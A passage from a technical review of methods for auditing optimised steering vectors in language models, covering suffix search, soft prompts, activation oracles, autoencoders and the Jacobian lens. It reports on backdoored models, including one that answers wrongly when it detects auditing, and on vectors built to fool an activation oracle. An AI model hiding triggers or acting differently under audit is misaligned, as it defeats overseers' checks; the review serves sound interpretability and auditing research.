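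The search was noisy here too. With $\alpha = 1$ instead of 2, ActGCG's rate on Gemma-2-2B was 53.3%. Running the same search with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gave 70.0%. Akar considers this difference to be within the normal variation between random seeds.

These figures show only that the replies were in German, not whether the suffix and the vector produced equally good German or made the same mistakes. This could matter because the optimised German vector in the ARENA replication produced ungrammatical sentences that a language detector might well have classified as German.

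A second vector, which changed how readily the models refuse requests, matched less well.

Akar also started the search from "Please answer in German" instead of the row of x's. The final rates were the same on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B and slightly lower on the two Qwen models, at 90.0% and 93.3%. Akar concludes that the search optimises each token separately and does not preserve a coherent instruction.

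The thesis doesn't report how close the activations from the instruction "Please answer in German" are to the steered ones before any optimisation. That figure would help in interpreting the others, because the instruction is a natural way to get German. If its activations were about as close to the steered ones as those of the optimised suffix, the vector would be acting much like an ordinary request. If the optimised suffix came much closer, it would be reproducing features of the steered state that a request lacks, and those features might have little to do with German.

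### One suffix for many questions

A suffix fitted to a single question may exploit something peculiar to that question. To rule this out, Akar optimised one suffix on the summed losses of 20 questions, then tested it on the 30 new ones. On Gemma-2-2B it produced German for 90.0% of the training questions and 73.3% of the new ones. The figures were 95.0% and 80.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 95.0% and 96.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

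The suffixes transferred very unevenly to other models. The Gemma suffix worked on 65.0% of questions with an older model of the same size but on only 5.0% with the larger Gemma-2-9B. The Qwen suffix worked on 95.0% with a smaller model and 60.0% with a larger one.

The suffixes were mostly unreadable, so after 125 steps Akar had a larger language model rewrite the current suffix as coherent text of the same length. The search then continued from the rewritten version for another 125 steps.

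| Gemma-2-2B suffix, tested on | No rewrite | GPT-5.5 rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, training questions | 90.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, new questions | 73.3% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Older 2B Gemma model | 65.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In the last two rows, the figures without a rewrite come from the 20 training questions and the others from the 30 new ones. This difference in questions can't explain a jump from 5% to 100%, because the new questions were, if anything, harder.

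The rewrite improved the behaviour without clearly improving the match. The loss jumped when the larger model replaced the suffix, fell again as the search resumed, and ended at about the same level as in the search without a rewrite. Akar suggests that a fresh start midway helps the search to explore. The larger model may also have picked up on traces of German in the garbled suffix and written something close to a request for German. Any competent model would follow such a request, whereas there is no reason to expect a match to one model's activations to carry over to another. That would explain the success on Gemma-2-9B, but it would also mean that the search found a working prompt partly by abandoning the match to the vector.

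This may be a good outcome for an auditor, who wants to find a prompt and not to match activations. But the final suffix may not be readable, because the search went on swapping tokens in the 20-token text for another 125 steps after the rewrite. Akar also tried asking for a rewrite only at the very end, which guarantees a coherent text, but the results worked less often than the suffixes the same model had rewritten midway. With Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5.5's final rewrite worked on 70.0% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B's on none, while the suffixes they had rewritten midway worked on 96.7% and 83.3% of new questions. With Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5.5's final rewrite worked on 93.3% of questions, and the suffix it had rewritten midway worked on 100.0% of new questions.

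### From the suffix back to a vector

Akar also ran the process in reverse, recovering a steering vector from text. For each of the 30 questions, Akar recorded Gemma-2-2B's activations at the template tokens with and without the optimised suffix, and took the difference as the steering vector. Akar then removed the suffix and added the vector at the same positions.

| Strength | Each question's own vector | Average of all 30 vectors |
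|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 80.0% |

The suffixes had moved the activations in a direction that makes the model write German even without a suffix, so their success did not depend only on their words. The recovered vectors did worse than the suffixes, perhaps because the model can keep attending to a suffix's tokens while it writes the reply, and the vector at the template tokens doesn't replace them.

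Averaging the vectors helped at both strengths. Each garbled suffix presumably leaves its own traces in the activations, unrelated to German, and these cancel in the average while the shared part remains. Akar does not report the cosine similarity between the average and the original German vector. That similarity would show whether the shared part is the direction the search aimed at or another one with the same effect.

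### Soft suffixes and nearest tokens

To find out how much the restriction to real tokens weakens the suffix, Akar replaced it with a soft suffix of 20 vectors that gradient descent can adjust directly. At $\alpha = 1$ the soft suffix produced German for 96.7% of questions on Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 53.3% and 80.0% for real tokens. At $\alpha = 2$ it still reached 93.3% on Gemma-2-2B but fell to 70.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, where the model often returned nothing. Akar thinks this target was too extreme for the model to turn into text.

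A soft suffix's success indicates how well the objective can be met when the suffix isn't restricted to tokens in the vocabulary. It doesn't show that a prompt can reach the steered state, because no user can type a soft suffix.

The obvious way to turn a soft suffix into a prompt is to replace each free vector with the nearest token embedding. Akar tried this, and the resulting texts produced no German replies. Rounding to the nearest token can destroy the effect. Suppose two neighbouring tokens have the embeddings $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the model switches language when the first number exceeds 0.4. Gradient descent may settle on $(0.45, 0)$. The nearest token is $(0, 0)$, which has no effect, and rounding makes an error of this kind at each of the 20 positions.

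Older work gives a more serious reason to distrust the nearest tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can do one task while its nearest tokens describe another. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and added a second term to the loss:

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p, p_d).$$

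$\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task, and the other term pulls the soft prompt $p$ towards the embeddings of a text $p_d$ chosen in advance, with a strength set by $\gamma$. The 62 chosen texts were either random sentences or instructions for unrelated tasks. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the tokens nearest to the soft prompt overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and accuracy fell by about 2% or less. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts.

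So even if a soft suffix for the Minecraft vector had decoded into a sentence about Minecraft, that would not prove that the sentence had the same effect as the suffix. A suffix with the same effect might have decoded into a sentence about gardening. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) sets out three ways to check whether the text version of a soft prompt is faithful: measure the distance between the two, compare the output scores they produce, or compare their performance on the task. Khashabi and colleagues' results undermine the first check, because their soft prompts lay near texts unrelated to the prompts' effects. Akar used the third.

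### Training a model to translate soft prompts

A model can put some of the information in a soft prompt into words, though not by rounding. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduced InSPEcT, which copies a soft prompt's internal representations into a second run of the same model. Examples in that second run lead the model to write a description of the task. The descriptions were often accurate for five classification tasks.

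In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They trained a soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of several hundred tasks that already had written instructions, then trained a second copy of the model to write each task's instructions from its soft prompt. They tested the translations as prompts on tasks the translator had not seen, scoring the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, or roughly 32% as much. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

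The low score is partly due to the limits of written instructions. On the training tasks, the human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 when Kongsomjit and colleagues used them as prompts. A quarter of the translations did at least as well as the human-written instructions for the same task. Some of what a soft prompt adds, such as the exact form of the expected answers, may have no short equivalent in words.

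When the translator failed, its output could still look convincing. For a set of film reviews rated from terrible to great, it wrote fluent instructions for sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and general information. Kongsomjit and colleagues did not test the method on steering vectors, and they expect each base model to need its own translator.

### When the search ends in gibberish

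The proposal of 2024 treats a nonsensical text as a warning sign. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues found in 2023 that searches produce nonsense even when a perfectly ordinary prompt would do. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from a readable prompt $p^*$, collected 100 replies to it, and used GCG to search for another prompt $p$ that makes those replies as likely as possible. They scored the result with the KL divergence,

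$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big],$$

which averages over replies $y$ to the original prompt and is 0 when the two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of replies. If one prompt produces German 90% of the time and English 10%, another with the same rates scores 0, and one that splits evenly scores about 0.37.

From the replies to "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. The search produced a jumble of word fragments from several languages, including "of stars", which scored 4.4. Across 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B, a search that started from GPT-4's guess found a prompt that matched better than the guess 92% of the time. Penalising improbable text to make the prompts more readable worsened the match on about 70% of prompts.

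A plain request had produced each of these behaviours, so they were natural by any standard. A search that ends in gibberish is therefore not evidence that a steering vector is an artefact. Readable prompts are rare among all possible texts, and nothing in the search favours them.

Melamed and colleagues' measure could also improve on a language detector. Researchers could sample replies from the steered model instead of the prompted one, then search for a prompt that makes those replies likely. The score would reflect everything in the replies, including errors. If the Minecraft vector makes a model recommend raw fish for wolves more often than any ordinary Minecraft prompt does, that difference would raise the score.

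The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. On 13 of the 14 models tested, which included the one used in the search, GPT-4 gave its top rating to the replies to more than half of the prompts. This may be because many of the prompts keep fragments of the original words. Akar's garbled suffix, by contrast, nearly always failed on Gemma-2-9B until a larger model rewrote it. Success on a different model is thus a useful sign that a text works through its meaning, since a match to one model's internals would not carry over. Kongsomjit and colleagues checked their translations this way and found them no less effective on GPT-4o-mini.

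A text found by search may also produce abnormal activations in the model. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites an analysis in which machine-made prompts often followed different activation paths through the layers from comparable natural text. Finding such a prompt proves that a prompt can produce the state, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary text comes anywhere near it.

### Searching for readable text

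One way to avoid gibberish is to make the search prefer fluent text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) does this with evolutionary prompt optimisation, or EPO, which looks for a text $t$ that maximises

$$f(t) - \lambda H(t).$$

Here $f(t)$ is how strongly the text activates a chosen direction, $H(t)$ is the text's average surprisal per token under a language model, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily surprisal is penalised. Suppose one text has an activation of 10 and a surprisal of 9, and another has 7 and 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the first scores higher, 5.5 to 5. With $\lambda = 1$ the second scores higher, 3 to 1. EPO uses several values of $\lambda$ at once, so it returns texts ranging from strange ones that activate the direction strongly to fluent ones that activate it weakly.

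The penalty alone seems to help little. Cardoso and colleagues took the prompts found for 60 sparse-autoencoder directions and had three people rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly the prompts showed what each direction responds to. A moderate penalty left the ratings almost unchanged, and heavier ones made the search worse at finding prompts that activate the direction. Strong activation mattered more, since prompts that activated a direction more strongly than any text in the reference collection were nearly always understandable, with or without a penalty.

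Letting another model rewrite the text during the search has worked somewhat better. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gave EPO's best texts to GPT-4o every 50 steps and put its variations back into the search. A second version froze the tokens that contributed most to the activation and had a diffusion language model fill in the rest. Among texts in the normal range of fluency, these versions activated the target direction more strongly than plain EPO for 57% and 60% of the 205 directions tested, respectively. The gains are modest but consistent with Akar's, and in both cases the rewriting model can change many tokens together, which GCG's single swaps can't.

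A fluent prompt can still meet the search's target in an unintended way. Graham and colleagues asked EPO to change one sentence in a short story about a politician's healthcare plan so that economists would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO replaced the sentence with one about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely, but as a medical word. A search for a prompt that matches a vector can go wrong in the same way, so people have to read the result and try it on new questions.

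Graham and colleagues' most useful result for steering vectors came from models with planted triggers. One model gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password. Searching for text that made the wrong answers likely recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens, because the loss barely changes until the whole password is there. Another model answered wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and the same kind of search also failed. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to detect the trigger in the model's activations and searched for text that activated the classifier's direction. These texts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. The experiment shows that a direction inside the model can be a far better guide to a prompt than the model's output,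 but it doesn't show that an auditor could have found the trigger unaided, because training the classifier required examples of it.

### Tracing an optimised vector

MELBO produces directions without examples of any trigger, so it could supply the guide that Graham and colleagues had to train. No published study appears to have tried this, or to have searched for a prompt that matches any other optimised vector. Akar's vectors were all contrastive and covered only two concepts. German is also a very easy case, because an obvious four-word instruction has the same effect.

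ActGCG would be more informative for optimised vectors if it were also run on random vectors as a control, which Akar did not do. The program would add a random vector of the same norm at the template tokens, build the target from it, and search for a suffix as before. If the loss fell as far as it does for the contrastive German vector, a 20-token text could approach almost any nearby state, and a close match would not show whether a vector is natural. If the loss stopped falling much earlier, researchers could use the German and random vectors as two ends of a scale and see where a MELBO vector falls between them.

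The choice of layer at which to match activations also matters. Most of an optimised vector may have no effect on later layers, as with the 800 perpendicular vectors that make a model write code. If so, a search that matches activations at the layer where the vector is added would spend much of its effort reproducing parts that have no effect. MELBO measures a vector's effect at a later target layer, and matching the steered activations there would focus the search more on the parts that do have an effect.

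The third change is to the loss, which penalises every difference from the steered state, relevant or not. A suffix may move the activation exactly as far along the vector as steering does and still have a high loss because it also changes other things, as Mishra and colleagues' added examples may have done. Such a suffix would score well if the search instead maximised the projection onto the vector, as EPO does with its chosen directions. However, a text can also score highly on projection through a component of the vector that has no effect. Using both measures would at least reveal a text that does well on one and badly on the other.

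The models that Mack and Turner fine-tuned would be convenient for testing all this, because the right answer is known. Some MELBO vectors made those models repeat a hostile phrase that normally appears only when the first two numbers in a sum are 0 and 1. A search could start from such a vector and a sum without the trigger, and be free to change any token. It would succeed if it put the 0 and the 1 in the right places. Its chances would depend on whether one correct digit already moves the activations part of the way towards the vector. If the model responds only to the pair, partly correct prompts would give the search no guidance, which is also why Graham and colleagues could not find the longer passwords.

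## Describing a vector in words and testing the description as a prompt

An auditor can describe the vector's effect in plain words and give that description to the unsteered model as a prompt, instead of searching over tokens. The German vector's effect is obvious from a single reply. Other vectors have effects that are harder to describe, and every method of describing them sometimes gives wrong descriptions.

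### Summarising what the steered model does

Mack and Turner described their vectors by reading what the steered model wrote. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* automates this for the components into which it splits a contrastive vector:

1. Rescale the component so that its length is a set multiple of the average activation's length.
2. Have the model answer 10 general instructions with the component added and without it.
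3. Show both sets of replies to a second language model, which writes down the concept that separates them.
4. Steer the model on 128 new instructions, and have another language model score each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits that concept.

A component has to average more than 1 to pass. The last step is essential because any two sets of 10 replies differ in some way, and a model asked to name a difference will name one. It would also help to show the second model two sets of unsteered replies and see what difference it reports.

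To test whether one description is enough for a vector, a language model named the most prominent concept that steering had added for each of another 128 instructions. If a vector has a single effect, these names should be similar. For a contrastive vector built from medical questions, their average similarity was 0.21, and they ranged from immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The average for the vector's four components was 0.33, and one component's names were nearly all diseases, such as diabetes and liver cirrhosis. "Discuss diseases" might work as a prompt for that component, but no short phrase would cover the whole vector.

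A summary covers only the behaviours that the chosen instructions bring out. A vector that made the model multiply instead of add would seem to do nothing if all the instructions asked for recipes or travel advice.

### Asking a model that reads activations

Researchers have also trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts that combined an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", with an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is, and recorded the activations at layer 15. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the conversation, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues then trained a copy of the Llama model, the decoder, to answer these questions from the activations. They sometimes left out the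 activations from the instruction because the decoder could otherwise learn to copy the word "pirate" from them.

In one test, the Llama model played one of 25 scientists, and the decoder received only Llama's activations on the user's messages. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which received the whole conversation. With an easier list of 25 famous people and characters, the advantage was 2.7 points.

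Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples, which also included yes-or-no questions about texts and the task of predicting neighbouring words. They call the result an activation oracle. To show it a vector $v$, they add the vector to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, near the start of the network:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

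Rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from any source, but it discards the length of $v$, so $(0, 3)$ and $(0, 30)$ become the same input. A MELBO vector's effect depends heavily on its length, so an oracle can at best describe what the direction means.

The oracles could recover some information that appeared nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that uses the model's internals. On models trained on facts about invented people, oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

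The most relevant test for steering vectors used differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle what was happening. The answers were typically good enough for an auditing program to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The oracle had not been trained on difference vectors, but these differences still came from real text, unlike an optimised vector.

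Oracles also give many wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found 38 of 77 answers about a model's reasoning vague or generic. When asked to predict the results of sums, an oracle kept answering 10 and 12, even when the true answers were numbers such as −8369 and 138. Another test used 54 pairs of identical phrases. In each pair, one phrase came from a model that had all the information it needed to solve a problem, and the other came from a model that did not. The oracle gave the same answer for both phrases in 53 pairs, which suggests that it relied mostly on the words.

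Adding a vector for pirates at low strength barely changed the text. A language model that read only the text detected no change, but the oracle did. At full strength, the steered model wrote only a row of fours, and the oracle returned nothing. An oracle might therefore help to describe a vector at strengths too low to visibly affect the text.

The probability an oracle assigns to its answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found an average gap of 25.5 percentage points between that probability and accuracy for an oracle for Qwen3-8B. Sampling the answer repeatedly and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence measure reduced the gap to 5.7 points. For a larger model, it reduced the gap from 13.1 to 10.3 points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest progress in reducing vague and false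 answers, partly from training on text that the studied model had written.

An oracle's failure to name a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name a particular concept even though a standard oracle could still recover it from the activations. The fine-tuned oracles were usually confident when they failed.

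### Optimising a vector until the oracle agrees

*Dreaming Vectors*, a blog post about some 20 hours of work on Gemma-2-9B-it, tested oracles by running them backwards. The experimenter asked an oracle "What group of animals is the model thinking about? Answer in one word." and adjusted a random vector $v$ by gradient descent until the oracle answered "Bird". The loss was

$$L(v) = \max\big(0,\ -\log p(\text{Bird} \mid v) - 0.01\big) + 5\,\big(\|v\| - 1\big)^2.$$

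The first term falls to zero once the oracle gives "Bird" a probability of at least 99%, and the second keeps the vector's length near 1. Pan and colleagues had already used their decoder's gradient similarly to control a model, but they changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

The experimenter then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it at layer 21 of the original model, which had not been used directly in the optimisation. When asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin, while the steered model listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

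This success is evidence that the oracle's answers depend on directions that the original model also uses. However, the experimenter chose the concept in advance, and by a rough estimate, most of the showcased effects appeared only about 40% of the time. The same procedure never produced a working vector for owls.

The oracle's answer poorly described some of the vectors that did have an effect. One vector, trained until the oracle said the user was a man, made the model suggest men's wedding clothes only when the experimenter subtracted it, so the description had the wrong sign. In another run, a vector trained for the same answer also made the model reply in Dutch, which the oracle's one-word answer did not indicate.

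The experimenter next looked for vectors that the oracle would identify as the target concept but that would not affect the model. The new loss also included the average squared change that the vector caused in the model's last-layer activations on neutral prompts. This worked in all three attempts for birds. The oracle again gave "Bird" a probability above 99%, but the change at the last layer was 1.5, compared with 52 for the ordinary bird vector. The steered model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, it started repeating itself and still named no birds. The method worked less reliably for other concepts.

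Two vectors can therefore get the same confident description when only one of them has the described effect. An oracle's description of an optimised vector is a hypothesis until someone steers the model with the vector and sees that effect. MELBO is unlikely to produce an inert vector like the bird one, though, because it rewards large changes to later activations, which the experimenter penalised when making the bird vector. A MELBO vector will have some effect, so the greater danger is that the oracle describes the wrong effect or only part of the real one.

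The oracle may also have said "bird" because the vector steered it, not because it read the vector. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, so adding the vector to its activations could push it towards that word. The experimenter thought this unlikely because the oracle receives the vector at layer 1, which represents concepts differently from layer 21, but could not rule it out without an oracle built from another model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a suitable tool, a single decoder that explains the activations of several models through a small adapter for each. If this decoder also described the working bird vector as being about birds, steering would be a less likely explanation.

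Nearly all the vectors found this way had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with contrastive vectors for the same concepts, although the oracle also matched the contrastive vectors to those concepts. This fits the evidence that many nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect, and it means one description may apply to many vectors.

### Turning the description back into a vector

A description would be easier to trust if it could reproduce the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system around this idea. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. They train both to make the result close to the original:

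$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Nobody asks the verbaliser a question, so it can't take a hint from the wording, as an oracle can. In three Claude models the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation among activations.

The reconstructor can also be used to test a description by steering. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".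 Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

An auditor could use the same method on the Minecraft vector by taking the description of an ordinary question's activation, editing it so that the question is about Minecraft, and reconstructing the difference. If that difference made the model give the same kind of answers as the optimised vector, the description would have captured much of what matters about the vector.

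The descriptions contain many false details, often naming a person or quoting a sentence that isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Good reconstruction only requires a text that distinguishes one activation from others, as a serial number would. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations.

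Steering vectors resemble differences between activations more than whole activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when researchers added one word's activation and subtracted another's, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the autoencoders' descriptions mostly named the target and rarely the subtracted word. A description of a contrastive German vector might therefore mention German but not the move away from English. The descriptions did reveal the secret word for most models trained to hide one.

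The language models in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) suit optimised vectors better because they explain a direction from the vector alone, without example texts. They can explain new directions without further training, but they were trained only on sparse-autoencoder directions, so their descriptions of a MELBO vector would need the same checks as an oracle's.

### The Jacobian lens

All these translators are trained networks with their own habits. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead uses the model's own response to small pushes. For each layer $\ell$, it computes how a small change to an activation alters the final activations at the same and later positions, and averages over positions and 1,000 texts:

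$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Power Steering uses a Jacobian from a single prompt. Averaging Jacobians over many texts removes effects specific to one context, leaving what an activation tends to make the model say in general.

Each token $w$ has an output direction $u_w$, which the model uses to score that token at the end. As Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write it, the token's lens vector at layer $\ell$ is

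$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w.$$

To first order, adding a steering vector $\theta$ raises the score of token $w$ by an amount proportional to $\langle v_w, \theta\rangle$. Ranking all tokens by this number shows which ones the vector promotes most.

The list can be repetitive, so a second method looks for a few words whose lens vectors have a weighted sum close to $\theta$. Suppose activations hold two numbers, $\theta = (3, 2)$, and the lens vectors for "Minecraft", "game" and "build" are $(1, 0)$, $(0.96, -0.28)$ and $(0, 1)$. The scores are 3, 2.32 and 2, so the top two words are "Minecraft" and "game", which mean much the same. The second method picks "Minecraft" first and subtracts three times its lens vector, which leaves $(0, 2)$. Against this remainder, "game" scores −0.56 and "build" scores 2, so it picks "build" next. Three parts "Minecraft" and two parts "build" reconstruct $\theta$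 exactly. In real models, the researchers usually allow at most 25 words and only positive amounts.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best combination of 16 lens vectors captured only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector, or a cosine similarity of about 0.25, but that small part had much of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and then swapped the item's representation for another's. Swapping only the part that the lens captured brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, scaled to the same size.

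An auditor could split an optimised vector in the same way and steer with each part. If the part of the Minecraft vector captured by the word list produced the game and the remainder produced the mistakes, the list would be a good basis for a prompt. If the remainder produced the game by itself, the list would have missed a part of the vector that is enough to produce the game.

The lens works better for vectors that introduce a subject than for vectors that change the form of a reply. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a sentence that needed an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear among the lens's top words unless the model was asked for the part of speech. The lens might also show nothing useful for a vector that makes a model work through sums step by step.

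The lens's output was mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model, where MELBO usually adds its vectors. Applying the lens instead to the change that the vector causes at the target layer would probably work better.

Words from the lens can mislead someone who turns them into a prompt. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applied the lens to a vector that contrasts Qwen3-32B's usual behaviour as an assistant with role-playing, computed separately in 31 languages. The first word in the decomposition was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. Someone who saw only "policies" or "subsidies" would probably write a prompt about government.

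The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and "Minecraft" may take two or more tokens in some models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this approach to phrases by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. The method draws its candidates partly from the source text, which an optimised vector lacks, so an auditor would have to supply the phrases. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* judges that the lens is finding something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results. An auditor can guard against this by settling on a description before testing it.

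### Comparing the prompt with the vector

Suppose these methods suggest the description "answers as if in Minecraft". *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains that the usual way to turn a description into a prompt is to place an instruction before the user's question, such as "Answer every question as if it were about Minecraft". The same idea can also be given as context, such as "I'm playing Minecraft". The instruction might make the model force the game into its answers, while the context might have no effect on some answers. The auditor should try both on practice questions, keep the one that matches the vector's effect more closely, and use new questions for the real comparison.

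The table shows what that comparison might look like on 200 new questions. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented results | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies set in Minecraft | 1% | 95% | 85% | 98% |
| Replies set in Minecraft that contain an error about the game | too few to judge | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Surprisal per token, given the prompt | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

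The last row adapts a measure from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). For a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $q$, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, s,\, q\big),$$

where $P$ is the unsteered model's probability and $s$ is the prompt. It measures how surprising a reply would be if the prompt had produced it. The prompted model's own replies provide the baseline, 0.9. The steered replies score 0.6 more, so their tokens are on average about 1.8 times less probable than the baseline's. The plain replies score 1.1 more than the baseline, so by this measure the vector moves the model a little under half of the way towards the prompt.

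Because $H$ is an average, it can hide a difference in a few important words. Suppose the question is which pickaxe can mine diamonds, for which the game requires iron or better. The prompted model might choose iron, stone and wood with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the steered model with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Both always answer about Minecraft, so their behaviour rates are identical. The KL divergence from the steered answers to the prompted ones is

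$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.08} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.02} \approx 0.31.$$

To judge whether 0.31 is large, the auditor could compute the same number for two differently worded prompts about the game.

The gap in the behaviour rate, 85% against 95%, is the least informative difference, because a slightly stronger vector might close it. It makes sense to adjust the vector's strength until the rates match before comparing errors and distributions.

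The gap in errors is more informative because the last column helps to explain it. When the model receives both the prompt and the vector, it knows which game the question is about, but 28% of its replies still contain errors. So the vector is interfering with what the model knows about Minecraft, as it may have done when the steered model recommended raw fish for taming a wolf. If the vector were only a weaker hint about the subject, adding the prompt would have made up for it, and the error rate would have fallen to about 10%.

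Interference need not mean that the behaviour is an artefact of optimisation. As controls, the auditor could repeat the test with the prompt and a random vector of the same norm, then with the prompt and a contrastive vector made from texts about Minecraft. A similar error rate with the random vector would suggest that any vector of that size causes such errors. If the contrastive vector caused as many errors, the problem would lie in adding a fixed vector at every token, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's conclusion that common steering methods do not reproduce the way prompts work. The interference would count against the optimised vector in particular only if that vector did clearly worse than both controls.

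A gap may also mean that the description is incomplete. The auditor can read the steered replies with the highest surprisal and look for something the prompt left out. If they all address a child, for example, adding "Explain it to a young player" to the prompt might reduce the surprisal of the steered replies from 1.5 to 1.1, which would show that much of the gap came from the prompt's wording. Repeated revision can go too far, because a long enough prompt could list the vector's mistakes one by one. Keeping the prompt short and using new questions after each revision would prevent that.

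If no short prompt reproduces the vector's full effect and the controls don't explain the difference, part of the effect has no counterpart in ordinary instructions. That part may be an artefact, but it could also be a real behaviour that is hard to request in words, since Kongsomjit and colleagues found that even human-written instructions fell far short of soft prompts.

A close match is most informative when the prompt sets up a situation without naming the behaviour. A chat model will say that it loves cheese if asked, so a prompt with that request would match Mack and Turner's cheese vectors even on a model that nobody had trained to love cheese. The match would show that a prompt can produce the behaviour, but not whether the model does it unasked, and it would reveal neither the hidden training nor the trigger. The auditor can use the description to decide which situations to try.
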